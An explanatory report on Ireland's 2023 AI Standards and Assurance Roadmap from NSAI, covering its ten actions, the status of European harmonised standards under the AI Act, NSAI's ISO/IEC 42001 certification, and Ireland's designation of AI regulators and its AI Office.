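# Ireland's 2023 AI Standards and Assurance Roadmap: contents, recommendations and follow-up

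## What is the roadmap, and why did Ireland commission it?

The National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI) published the *AI Standards & Assurance Roadmap* in July 2023. The 28-page document is a plan for getting Ireland ready for the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's law on AI systems. Some of its ten actions concern standards, which are documents, agreed by consensus, that set requirements or guidance for a product, process or service. Others concern AI assurance, meaning the audits, certification, assessments and monitoring that organisations use to show that an AI system meets requirements. The roadmap creates no legal duties.

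Two junior ministers, Neale Richmond and Dara Calleary, launched the roadmap on 18 July 2023. NSAI (2023) said in its launch notice that the aim was to help Irish enterprises and organisations adopt AI safely and ethically, using published standards and others still in development. Richmond talked mostly about competitiveness and early adoption, but also called the roadmap "a key part of our readiness initiatives" for the AI Act. The roadmap was therefore meant to serve both economic growth and legal readiness, but legal readiness became the dominant reason only after the work had begun.

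### What NSAI does

A 1996 Act established NSAI, which answers to a minister in Ireland's enterprise department, now the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment ("the Department"). According to NSAI's *What We Do*, it develops Irish standards, represents Ireland in the European and international standards bodies, and publishes and sells the resulting documents.

NSAI also charges companies a fee to certify that a product or management system meets a given standard. According to *FOI Requests*, NSAI's page on public access to its records, companies in sectors such as medical devices cannot sell without approval from a designated body, while others seek certification voluntarily to run more efficiently or reassure their buyers. NSAI charges on a cost-recovery basis and gets part of its funding from a government grant. It says it "does not make public policy" but supplies the technical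 means for other state bodies to carry out theirs.

The plan to expand the use of AI standards and certification therefore also covered two of NSAI's own lines of work, which matters when reading the list of who leads what.

### How standards and product law fit together

Suppose a company wants to sell a teddy bear in the EU. *Directive 2009/48/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the toy safety law, sets general safety requirements but does not specify how firmly the bear's eyes must be attached or how to test them.

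A harmonised standard supplies that sort of detail. The consolidated text of the directive on EUR-Lex (2022), the EU's law database, defines it as a standard that a recognised European standards body adopts at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a bear that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only to those requirements, so if the standard covers loose parts but not flammability, the manufacturer still has to show separately that the bear is safe near a flame.

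Before selling the bear, the manufacturer must also carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets its legal requirements. If harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements and the manufacturer has applied them, it can do the assessment itself. If suitable standards do not exist, or the manufacturer has not followed them in full, it must submit the toy to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under that law. A public authority called the notifying authority designates and monitors these bodies.

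Like EU toy safety law, the AI Act follows a template that EU lawyers call the New Legislative Framework. The Act's main product requirements apply to categories of AI system that it calls "high-risk", though its rules on who must do the assessment differ from those for toys. For an Irish company facing such a law, it matters whether the standards exist, whether anyone nearby understands them, and whether a body is available to assess the system if the law requires an outside check. NSAI already had experience with this kind of regulation as a notified body for construction products, medical devices and measuring instruments.

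### From jobs policy to AI Act preparation

The roadmap grew out of employment policy. In March 2019 the government published *Future Jobs Ireland 2019* (Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation, 2019), a plan to make the economy less vulnerable to technological change and less dependent on a few highly productive multinationals. It proposed setting up "Top Teams", temporary groups with specific terms of reference and a small core of major stakeholders. Each would remove barriers to growth in a sector where no single organisation could do so alone. The department chose artificial intelligence, technology in government and offshore renewable energy as the subjects for pilots in 2019.

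The AI team's job was to help carry out a national AI strategy, which did not yet exist, and to help companies use AI in their products and services. The plan's description of the team did not mention standards, but elsewhere the department listed AI among the fields where common standards could speed up digitisation, and it saw NSAI as a bridge between standards and Irish business.

These two strands came together in 2020, when the Department asked NSAI to lead a Top Team on Standards in AI. NSAI drew up terms of reference and finished an interim report in August 2020 to guide the members. In April 2021, the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act. NSAI's *Paper outlining the deliberations of the Top Team on Standards in AI* (2023) records that the plenary opened the following month. The members therefore began their discussions with a draft law that had not existed when NSAI wrote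 the interim report.

The Top Team held two plenary meetings and divided its work among four groups:

- small and medium-sized companies and start-ups;
- multinational companies;
- research, development and innovation;
- legal and societal questions.

NSAI's *Top Teams for Standards in Artificial Intelligence* gives the fullest account of the process. NSAI invited the members of the four groups, who worked unpaid. Each group met several times under Covid restrictions and sent a summary to NSAI's organising team, which merged and aligned the findings.

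The government requested the roadmap as part of its first national AI strategy, *AI – Here for Good*, launched on 8 July 2021. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's announcement, *Taoiseach and Minister Troy launch Government Roadmap for AI in Ireland*, listed "a standards and assurance roadmap for AI" as the last of eleven key deliverables. The strategy gave that task to the Top Team. A month later, the Oireachtas Library & Research Service's *The National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy in a European context* (2021) described the aim as a roadmap for AI standardisation that would build on Ireland's existing strength in the field. NSAI published the roadmap two years after the strategy. By then it was presenting the actions as "rooted in supporting Ireland's implementation of the EU AI Act", a purpose the 2019 jobs plan could not have included because it predated the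 Act.

### Who took part

Annex A of the roadmap names 53 participants and gives an organisation for each. Sorted by employer, they fall out roughly as follows.

| Type of organisation | Participants (approx.) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research centres | 21 | Dublin City University, University College Cork, CeADAR |
| Multinational companies | 15 | IBM, Microsoft, Huawei, Accenture, Stripe |
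| State bodies | 7 | IDA, Enterprise Ireland, Health Products Regulatory Authority |
| Smaller technology companies | 7 | Soapbox Labs, Webio, Newswhip |
| Others | 3 | a law firm, a start-up centre, the Irish Computer Society |

Three of the seven people from state bodies worked for either IDA, which promotes foreign investment, or Enterprise Ireland, which promotes Irish-owned business. Two came from regulators, one for health products and one for competition and consumer protection. Another worked in NSAI's medical device certification arm.

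NSAI describes the membership as spanning industry, academia, civil society and the private and public sectors, but the list in the annex includes no trade union, consumer association, or civil liberties, disability or patients' organisation. The Irish Computer Society, a professional body, is probably the closest to a civil society group. Ireland's data protection regulator and its human rights and equality commission are also missing. NSAI's acknowledgements at the front of the roadmap fit the annex better, as the groups it thanks by type are academics, multinationals, start-ups and small companies, and legal experts.

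Only one participant, an official from the consumer regulator, had the job of representing workers or consumers. Affiliation is only a rough guide to what people argued for, since a university researcher may argue the public's case harder than a lobby group would. The annex also does not show who sat in the legal and societal group.

### The law as it stood in July 2023

When the ministers launched the roadmap, the AI Act was still a proposal. Ireland was taking part in EU negotiations on the text, and NSAI judged that the legislative process was near its end.

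The proposal sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, would have to meet detailed requirements and pass a conformity assessment. A third level would require transparency, so that people would know when they were dealing with a chatbot. Everything else, such as spam filters, would face little or no new regulation. The rules would also apply to providers outside the EU whose systems affected people inside it.

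In May 2023, before the law was settled, the Commission formally asked the European standards bodies for supporting standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity. The drafters were therefore working towards legal requirements whose wording could still change. The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal from September 2022 on compensation for people harmed by AI systems, was also under negotiation.

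NSAI still needed a date to plan around. For several actions, the timeline column refers to an implementation period of two years from the Act's adoption, followed by "(projected 2025)". 2025 could be the year of adoption or the year the two-year period ends. The second reading makes much more sense, because the document was written in mid-2023, when the Act was supposedly close to completion. On that reading, NSAI expected the Act to be adopted within months and to apply from some time in 2025, which left about two years to prepare.

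### Two documents, ten actions

In July 2023, NSAI published two documents from the Top Team's work, each listing the same 53 names. The 16-page companion paper records the members' discussions under headings that match parts of the national AI strategy: regulation, skills and research, the use of AI in business, and testing and data. It covers much more than standards, including tax reliefs, funding for start-ups, supervised test environments and complaint procedures for people harmed by AI. Its points are observations, and it doesn't set deadlines or make any organisation responsible for acting on them.

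The roadmap is narrower and more specific. Its table gives each action a performance indicator, a link to the national strategy, a lead and a timeline, but has no column for cost. NSAI's staff drafted both documents from the groups' contributions and did not attribute any point to a particular member or working group. The ten actions are therefore best read as NSAI's summary of the advice it received.

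NSAI alone leads the first five actions and shares the lead on the next four. The tenth falls to a national AI supervisory authority that Ireland had not yet designated. Nine of the ten timelines include the word "ongoing", and five contain nothing else. Only Action 1 has a target date independent of the AI Act's timetable. That date was early 2024, and it depended on the completion of key European standards. The "mirror committee" in Action 6 is NSAI's national committee of experts, who follow, comment on and vote on European and international AI standards.

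| No. | Subject | Category | Lead | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guide matching standards to the AI Act | Standards | NSAI | Ongoing; early 2024, if key standards are ready |
| 2 | Awareness campaign and catalogue of use cases | Standards and assurance | NSAI | Ongoing |
| 3 | Notified body status and certification schemes | Assurance | NSAI | Ongoing; complete before the Act applies (projected 2025) |
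| 4 | Guide to AI certification | Assurance | NSAI | Same as Action 3 |
| 5 | Irish influence on international standards | Standards | NSAI | Ongoing |
| 6 | Broader membership of the mirror committee | Standards | NSAI, the Department | Ongoing |
| 7 | National regulators and assurance procedures | Assurance | The Department, AI supervisory authority, NSAI, other authorities and notified bodies | Ongoing; complete before the Act applies (projected 2025) |
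| 8 | Possible funding for experts to attend standards meetings | Standards | NSAI, the Department | Ongoing |
| 9 | Closer links between standards and research | Standards | NSAI, the Department | Ongoing |
| 10 | Tool for classifying AI systems by risk | Standards and assurance | AI supervisory authority | Complete before the Act applies |

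## What did the roadmap say about AI standards, and what followed?

Five of the ten actions deal with standards alone, and two more deal with them in part. These actions were based on the expectation that standards would reach Irish companies in three stages: international experts would write them, the European standards bodies would adopt them, and the Commission would recognise them as harmonised standards under the AI Act. NSAI gave top priority to standards for management systems and risk management, and it hoped to rely on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for an organisation's AI management system, for conformity assessment. International experts have since written ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards bodies have adopted it, but there is no sign that the Commission has recognised it as a harmonised standard.

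### Who writes AI standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up their own committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. To prepare for it, a focus group of more than 80 experts had written a plan for European AI standards. JTC 21 writes new standards and also adopts SC 42 standards that suit European aims.

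NSAI described two other bodies in the roadmap but gave neither a role in the actions. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, works on protecting AI systems from attack, among other things. The IEEE, an engineers' association, has its own certification programme and a series of standards on ethical questions such as algorithmic bias and privacy.

Under cooperation agreements, CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as a European one. National bodies in 34 countries then adopt it unchanged. Each adoption adds a prefix to the standard's name, so ISO/IEC 42001 becomes EN ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe and I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001 in Ireland.

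The European Commission checks whether a European standard accurately reflects the AI Act before citing it in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. Publication by CEN and CENELEC alone does not make the standard a harmonised one.

NSAI wrote in 2023 that many of the necessary standards were at an advanced stage. Its annex supports that better for SC 42 than for JTC 21. The SC 42 list has 56 entries, about a third already published. The JTC 21 list has 19, including nine adoptions of international documents. JTC 21 had published two standards, one on terminology and one on how machine-learning systems fit together, and both came from SC 42. No title on its list mentioned logging, human oversight, cybersecurity or quality management, though the Commission had requested standards on all of these two months earlier. An entry on "trustworthiness" may have been meant to cover some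 of them.

### Influence instead of national standards

NSAI's main choice was to put Irish effort into shaping European and international standards. None of the ten actions proposes an Irish AI standard.

This was sensible because a purely Irish standard could not have given a presumption of conformity and would have been of little use to a company selling across the EU. NSAI also argued that Ireland, as host to many of the world's largest technology companies, had an opportunity and a responsibility to lead on standards for responsible AI.

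The drawback is that Ireland did not control the timetable. It could send experts, comment and vote, but it could not make JTC 21 finish the standards, and Irish guidance on them had to wait until they were done.

### Why management systems came first

NSAI ranked standards for AI management systems and risk management above all others because it expected assessors to use them when checking compliance with the AI Act. The management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was also nearly ready and had reached its final draft by July 2023. NSAI wrote that this standard was intended to "provide the basis for conformity assessment procedures".

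Ireland had helped develop standards on both subjects. A member of NSAI's mirror committee was project editor of ISO/IEC 42001, and the SC 42 working group that Ireland led had produced ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. NSAI therefore knew both projects first-hand, though nothing in the roadmap suggests that Ireland's involvement determined the ranking.

Others expected much the same of ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in December 2023. A month later, the law firm DLA Piper's *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024) predicted that CEN and CENELEC would adopt the standard and that it would "therefore" become a harmonised standard. That inference was weak because adoption and harmonisation are separate decisions.

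### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers, and what the law asks for

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation. Dudley (2024), an executive at NSAI Inc, describes its core as seven clauses:

- the organisation's context, including what its stakeholders need;
- leadership and an AI policy;
- planning for risks and setting objectives;
- resources, skills and documentation;
- day-to-day operation, including assessments of an AI system's impact;
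- monitoring, internal audit and management review;
- correcting faults and improving.

An annex adds controls on matters such as data management and transparency, 39 of them by Dudley's count.

For example, an auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 to assess a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would ask whether the company has an AI policy, whether it assesses risks and impacts, and whether managers act on the results. The company could pass without the auditor establishing that the software is accurate enough, or that someone could reconstruct a bad decision from its logs.

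Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set requirements for the high-risk system itself, covering risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's revised standardisation request ties the presumption of conformity to those articles. Article 17 separately requires the provider to run a quality management system, including procedures for testing, monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents.

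ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to Article 17 but matches it only loosely, because an organisation using the standard sets its own AI objectives, whereas Article 17 is about complying with the Act. In its May 2023 request, which NSAI reproduced at the back of the roadmap, the Commission asked for a standard on "quality management systems for providers of AI systems", including monitoring after sale, rather than one for a general AI management system.

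JTC 21 responded to that item by drafting a new standard, prEN 18286 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith called the draft a "home-grown" European standard, intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Smith also wrote that "quality" here means compliance, which is probably the best short explanation of why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough.

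ISO/IEC 42001 might also have gained legal weight through a binding reference in a harmonised standard, which would have made following it part of following that standard. But Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the drafters of prEN 18286 deliberately avoided such references. Instead, they put tables in non-binding annexes to show how the draft relates to other standards.

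NSAI's expectation was understandable in mid-2023, because an international standard can become a harmonised one. NSAI (2024) still made that point a year later, with the condition that the standard must align with the aims of the AI legislation. But the roadmap treated a standard for managing AI in general as though it would also be used to assess compliance with a product law.

The same thing happened with risk management. JTC 21's list in 2023 included adopting ISO/IEC 23894, but that document only offers guidance. For the AI Act, the committee has drafted prEN 18228, which sets requirements.

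### Adopted in Ireland, but apparently not cited

Ireland has adopted the 2023 standard ISO/IEC 42001 without changing its text. NSAI published the Irish edition on 2 April 2026, according to the entry in its online shop, *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). JTC 21 was already working on the adoption in July 2023, almost three years earlier.

In the same entry, NSAI tells buyers to check whether a harmonised standard appears in the Official Journal. There is no public sign that the Irish edition of ISO/IEC 42001 does. CEN and CENELEC announced the finished EN 18286 on 30 July 2026, almost four months after the Irish edition came out, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented EN 18286 as the first standard in support of the AI Act. Reports of the Commission's citation decision that October mention EN 18286 but not ISO/IEC 42001.

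A company can still use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its work or reassure customers, and NSAI offers certification against it. But on this evidence, an Irish provider of a high-risk system cannot rely on that certification for a presumption of conformity.

### Late standards

EN 18286 is the one clear success so far. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* records that JTC 21's draft went out on 30 October 2025 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies and other interested parties comment. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal.

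Most of the rest were still drafts in the summer of 2026. The table uses titles to match the ten subjects of the May 2023 request with the main projects in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body.

| Subject the Commission requested | Main European project | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
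| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias | Drafts |
| Record-keeping through logs | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency and information for users | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, on computer vision | Draft |
| Robustness | No separate project among those listed | – |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
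| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The company with the recruitment software now has a recognised standard for its quality management system, but the July list included no finished European standard it could use to show that the software itself meets the requirements on data, logging or oversight. Work on risk management, one of NSAI's two priorities, has also been slow. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) that JTC 21 had finalised the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, but that a change to its scope was still awaiting approval. The cover of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), shows that the enquiry began in May.

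Several things slowed the work down. The Commission had to revise its request to match the final law. Experts also struggled to agree on what the Irish Computer Society's *Harmonised Standards for the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls "foundational issues" about the Act's requirements and their scope. And JTC 21 chose to write new texts on subjects that international documents already covered, which probably made the standards more useful in law but took longer.

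In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary" measure that lets a standard skip the final formal vote if the enquiry on its draft goes well. The committee will then deal with any comments in the next edition. The law firm CMS reported that a smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts, and that several JTC 21 members had warned of damage to consensus. EN 18286 seems not to have used the shortcut, since its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows a formal vote closing on 11 June 2026.

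Complaints about the process have continued. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, called for more openness in how the standards bodies do this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

In the July 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, EU lawmakers cited "the delayed preparation of standards" and postponed the Act's full effect from August 2027 to 2028. NSAI had planned on standards being ready before the law applied.

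### Action 1: a guide to the standards

A search of NSAI's website found a general article from July 2024 on standards and the AI Act, but not the promised guide on the subject. NSAI may have produced the guide in a form that is hard to find, or shared it without putting it online.

The early 2024 target depended on key European standards being ready, so it is hard to call this a missed deadline. No harmonised standard for the AI Act existed then, and the first arrived more than two and a half years later. Waiting also made sense because a guide written in early 2024 might well have directed companies to ISO/IEC 42001 for their legal duties, as DLA Piper did, and they would have had to reconsider their approach when EN 18286 appeared.

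Still, other organisations published provisional versions or started on them. The ADAPT Centre's *Interpreting the EU AI Act for Industry* (2023) describes a project at that Irish research centre to map the Act against management standards, drawing on similar work for EU data protection law. ADAPT had a member on the Top Team, so this expertise was readily available. ETSI (2025) compared its own work plan with the Act to look for gaps. ETUC's newsletter included a table of the planned harmonised standards, and JTC 21 is drafting its own overview. NSAI could have published something similar, with a date and a warning that the list would change. Even a page explaining that ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 serve different purposes would be useful to a small company.

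### Action 5: Irish influence

NSAI already had a strong position in SC 42. In 2023 an Irish expert convened its working group on AI trustworthiness, and NSAI provided the group's secretariat as well as the editor of ISO/IEC 42001. The trustworthiness group accounted for 15 of the 56 SC 42 entries in the roadmap's annex, more than any other group, including work on bias, robustness, transparency and explainability.

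NSAI was less specific about its role in JTC 21. It wrote that its experts were active in the committee's working groups and in discussions of the Commission's request, and that some members of the mirror committee held leadership roles at EU level, but it did not name a specific post in JTC 21. The roles it did name were in the international committee, SC 42, whereas JTC 21 later wrote the first standard to gain legal effect under the AI Act. Work in SC 42 can feed into European standards, but it doesn't guarantee a say in the standards JTC 21 writes itself.

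The clearest later sign of Irish involvement in JTC 21 is the committee's plenary meeting in Dublin from 12 to 14 February 2024, which NSAI and Microsoft Ireland co-hosted at Microsoft's offices. More than 80 experts attended, according to NSAI's *Ireland hosts plenary sessions on standards development in AI*. The meeting was the committee's first plenary since EU negotiators had provisionally agreed on the Act, and it coincided with a key vote in the European Parliament's committees. NSAI and ADAPT held a public panel discussion alongside the plenary at Trinity Business School.

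Hosting the event gave Irish experts and officials access to the people drafting the standards at a useful time, but it is weak evidence that they influenced the drafts. In its account of the event, NSAI does not credit any change in a standard to an Irish proposal. Comparing the convenor and editor posts that Irish experts hold today with those they held in 2023, especially in JTC 21, would be a better test. The roadmap measures Action 5 by the "extent of engagement" of Irish stakeholders but sets no baseline or target, so NSAI could report almost any level of activity as progress.

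## What did it recommend on certification and oversight, and was it done?

NSAI now offers to certify companies' AI management systems, as it said it would in 2023. It also planned to become a notified body under the AI Act, but a search of news coverage found no report that it has been designated, and the case for designating it has since weakened. The government carried out much of the roadmap's plan for oversight by naming 15 authorities and setting up an AI Office. NSAI has no regulatory role among them.

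### The plan to become a notified body

In Action 3, NSAI wrote that it was "commencing preparations" to seek designation as an AI notified body and to roll out certification schemes. It did not commit to a date for applying. The action's performance indicator was a "national conformity assessment / certification scheme in place", so either kind of scheme might count as success.

NSAI's main reason was its experience as a notified body for medical devices, measuring instruments and construction products. It also expected to have to assess AI in medical devices anyway. Geraldine Larkin, its chief executive in 2023, wrote in the foreword that an Irish notified body would be "a vital support for Irish businesses".

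Medical devices were the strongest part of that argument. Section A of the AI Act's Annex I lists twelve EU product laws under which AI in a product can count as high-risk. Two of them cover medical devices and diagnostic tests, but none covers measuring instruments or construction products. NSAI's work on measuring instruments and construction products shows that it can run assessments, but doesn't lead to any under the AI Act.

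In August 2026, NSAI confirmed that it was withdrawing from medical device testing and intended to close the division, according to The Irish Times' *National Standards Authority of Ireland plans up to 20 redundancies* (2026). It may keep its legal status as a notified body for devices for a while, but without device assessors it would be unlikely to be able to assess the AI inside them.

It is unclear whether NSAI applied for the AI role. It could have applied from August 2025, when the Act's rules on notified bodies took effect.

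### Who assesses a high-risk system

Larkin also wrote that high-risk systems would demonstrate conformity "through the conformity assessment work of notified bodies". Under Article 43 of the final Act, only some high-risk systems do so through notified bodies.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, such as face recognition, whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
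| Biometric system whose provider has not, or cannot because the standards don't exist | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| AI in a product such as a medical device or lift | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body |

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, providers would assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, so Larkin's sentence was already too broad when she wrote it. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for members of the Irish parliament, similarly describes notified bodies as responsible for assessing high-risk AI before sale, without mentioning self-assessment at that point.

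An Irish AI notified body would therefore have a small market. Among stand-alone systems, it could assess only biometric ones. The delay in writing harmonised standards increases demand for these assessments for now, because providers can't choose self-assessment until they can apply those standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. But when the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority (a public body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems) does the assessment instead. In Ireland, this would be the Data Protection Commission.

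For AI built into products, the AI assessment is part of the product's usual assessment, so the work goes mostly to notified bodies that already know the product. The 2026 amendments to the Act also shrank the market for these assessments. Lynch and Davis explain that the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI-enabled machinery.

Irish companies can also hire a notified body in another EU country, and its certificate is valid throughout the EU. A local body would still be convenient, and would matter more if foreign ones had long queues. But most Irish providers of high-risk AI would probably never need a notified body, so calling a local one "vital" was an overstatement.

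The same misunderstanding affects another of the roadmap's indicators. Under Action 2, NSAI proposed to measure the share of high-risk systems on the Commission's register that an Irish notified body had assessed. That register is for stand-alone systems, most of which providers assess themselves, so the share would stay close to zero even if NSAI became a notified body that assessed many systems.

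### Certification against ISO/IEC 42001

The other half of Action 3 has produced a service. NSAI certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. A company first compares its own practices with the standard and fixes the gaps, and then goes through these steps:

1. **Application.** The company describes its AI systems, how sensitive their uses are and how much it depends on outside suppliers. NSAI prepares a quotation and agrees dates.
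2. **Stage 1.** Auditors check whether the company is ready. They review its documents, the scope of the system, management's commitment and the initial design of the controls, and discuss any gaps.
3. **Stage 2.** Auditors examine whether the company has put the system into practice and whether it works and meets the standard.
4. **Decision.** NSAI makes the certification decision independently, under rules that also cover refusal, suspension and withdrawal.
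5. **Maintenance.** Auditors return for surveillance audits, typically once a year, and the company must go through recertification every three years.

NSAI sets the length of the audit in two parts. The number of people involved in the AI life cycle, including part-time staff and contractors, gives a base time. NSAI then raises or lowers it by percentages that depend on the company's answers in NSAI's *Request For Quotation*. Applicants grade themselves from 1 to 3 on five factors:

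- how critical or regulated their sector is;
- how many controls they have in place;
- how many AI systems they have for their size;
- whether any system has a high-risk use;
- how far they depend on suppliers.

NSAI explains the calculation to each client but does not publish the base times or percentages with the form.

For example, if a company of 60 people sells software for ranking job applicants and 15 of them work on AI, the base audit time depends on those 15. The company would give itself the highest grade for high-risk use, and perhaps also for suppliers if the software runs on another firm's language model. Its audit should take longer than one for a team of 15 that only forecasts stock levels.

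If the company passes, it must still do all of the assessment that the AI Act requires before it can sell the software. For recruitment software, the provider does this assessment itself. The company must check its quality management system against Article 17 of the Act and the software's technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems. It must also check that its design process and its plans for monitoring the software after sale match that documentation. Then it signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system. The policies and records it prepared for NSAI will save it some work, but the certificate is not needed for any of these steps and cannot replace any of them.

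A certificate would not replace a notified body's assessment, even if NSAI carried out both the certification and the assessment. An applicant for certification can declare on NSAI's form that it will not share its source code, raw datasets or security logs with the auditors. But a notified body assessing a biometric system under the Act has a right to see the training and testing data where relevant, and in some circumstances the trained model.

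NSAI could be clearer to buyers about what certification covers. It promotes certification as "a ready-made framework to demonstrate compliance" with new AI rules, on a page that never mentions the AI Act. A small company could easily read that as a promise that the certificate covers its legal duties.

NSAI's page on the service gives no start date, accreditation status or number of certificates issued. Accreditation would mean that an independent body had checked NSAI's competence as a certifier. In July 2023, ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for organisations that audit AI management systems, was still a committee draft. The application form refers to the April 2026 Irish edition of the standard and has "Rev. DRAFT" in its footer, which suggests that the current version of the service is fairly new.

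### Action 4: a guide to certification

NSAI also promised a guide for industry on AI certification and the processes in the AI Act. Its certification page covers part of this by explaining how to prepare for an audit, apply for a certificate and keep it. The page omits the conformity assessment routes in Article 43, which a company needs to understand before deciding whether to pay for certification. It is unclear whether NSAI has published a separate guide.

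NSAI is in a slightly awkward position to write such a guide because it sells certification, and the most useful advice for many Irish providers would be that the Act doesn't require them to buy any.

### Action 7: naming the authorities

The roadmap called for Ireland to name its AI regulators early, so that they could prepare and organisations could apply to become notified bodies "at the earliest possible opportunity". The Department held a public consultation in May 2024 on how to arrange the regulators, and on 4 March 2025 the government chose what it called a distributed model, in which existing regulators would each enforce the Act in their own fields. It named eight of them, including the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission, and left the choice of a lead regulator until later.

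Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, signed the legal designations on 25 July 2025, eight days before the EU deadline. The Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025) lists four notifying authorities, each responsible for different products.

| Notifying authority | Products |
|---|---|
| Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Machinery, toys, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, pressure equipment, protective equipment, gas appliances |
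| Minister for Transport | Recreational craft, cableways |
| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Medical devices, diagnostic tests |
| Commission for Communications Regulation | Radio equipment |

The regulations seem to leave a gap. They tie all four authorities to product laws and none to stand-alone biometric systems, the category for which a specialist AI notified body would be most useful. It is hard to tell from the July 2025 text where NSAI or anyone else should have applied for that work. The enterprise minister, a general competent authority under the same regulations, may have been meant to handle applications, or a later amendment may have settled the matter.

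In September 2025, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025) announced 15 competent authorities and described Ireland as one of the first six member states to reach that stage. The announcement may have come before all 15 were legally designated. Five of them, including the media regulator and the Workplace Relations Commission, were late additions that needed an amendment to the July regulations. According to Lynch and Davis, the government's outline of its AI bill, published in February 2026, still treated that amendment as in progress.

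Ireland completed this part of Action 7 on time and earlier than most of the EU. It couldn't have done it much sooner, because the Act only entered into force in August 2024.

### The AI Office and the "focal point"

The regulators also needed powers, which the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 gave them. The Dáil, the lower house of parliament, dealt with the bill in under two weeks, according to *A deep dive into the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Matheson. President Catherine Connolly signed it that summer.

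Under the Bill, market surveillance authorities can enter premises, demand documents and datasets, and in limited circumstances ask for source code. Independent adjudicators decide on fines, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses of AI. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%, for notified bodies as well as for companies that make or use AI.

The Bill also created the AI Office of Ireland, which the Department had promised by 2 August 2026. The Irish Times reported on 5 August that the government had appointed a chairwoman and board (*Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026), and The Avondhu reported the next day that the Office had been established (*AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026*, 2026).

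The companion paper had called for a single focal point for AI, and the Department described the Office as "a focal point for AI in Ireland". This is a fair description of its role in contact and coordination. The Office deals with the Commission and other member states, helps the Irish authorities share information and expertise, keeps a register of serious incidents and banned uses, and runs the regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment.

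But the Office is not a single regulator. A bank with a credit-scoring system will still answer to the Central Bank, and none of the functions that Lynch and Davis list would let the Office overrule the Central Bank. The minister told parliament that he would make the Office a market surveillance authority by a later order, which would give it some enforcement work of its own. Spain came closer to the companion paper's idea by setting up a dedicated AI supervision agency.

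The Irish model uses regulators that already know their sectors, such as the Central Bank for lending and the health products regulator for devices, but many bodies now need AI expertise at the same time. The Irish Times (2026) headed its editorial on the subject "spreading the burden widely". Funding may prove to be the hardest part. The government's February outline would have let the authorities charge a levy on the companies they regulate, but the Bill dropped it, and Matheson reports that the authorities will have to rely on their existing budgets.

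The minister can also limit the Office's independence by directing it in writing to follow government AI policy, but cannot direct it on fines or on how it coordinates the regulators.

### Where NSAI fits

NSAI is neither one of the 15 authorities nor a notifying authority. This is consistent with its plan to assess AI systems as a notified body, because Article 28 of the Act bars notifying authorities, which decide who may do that work, from doing it themselves.

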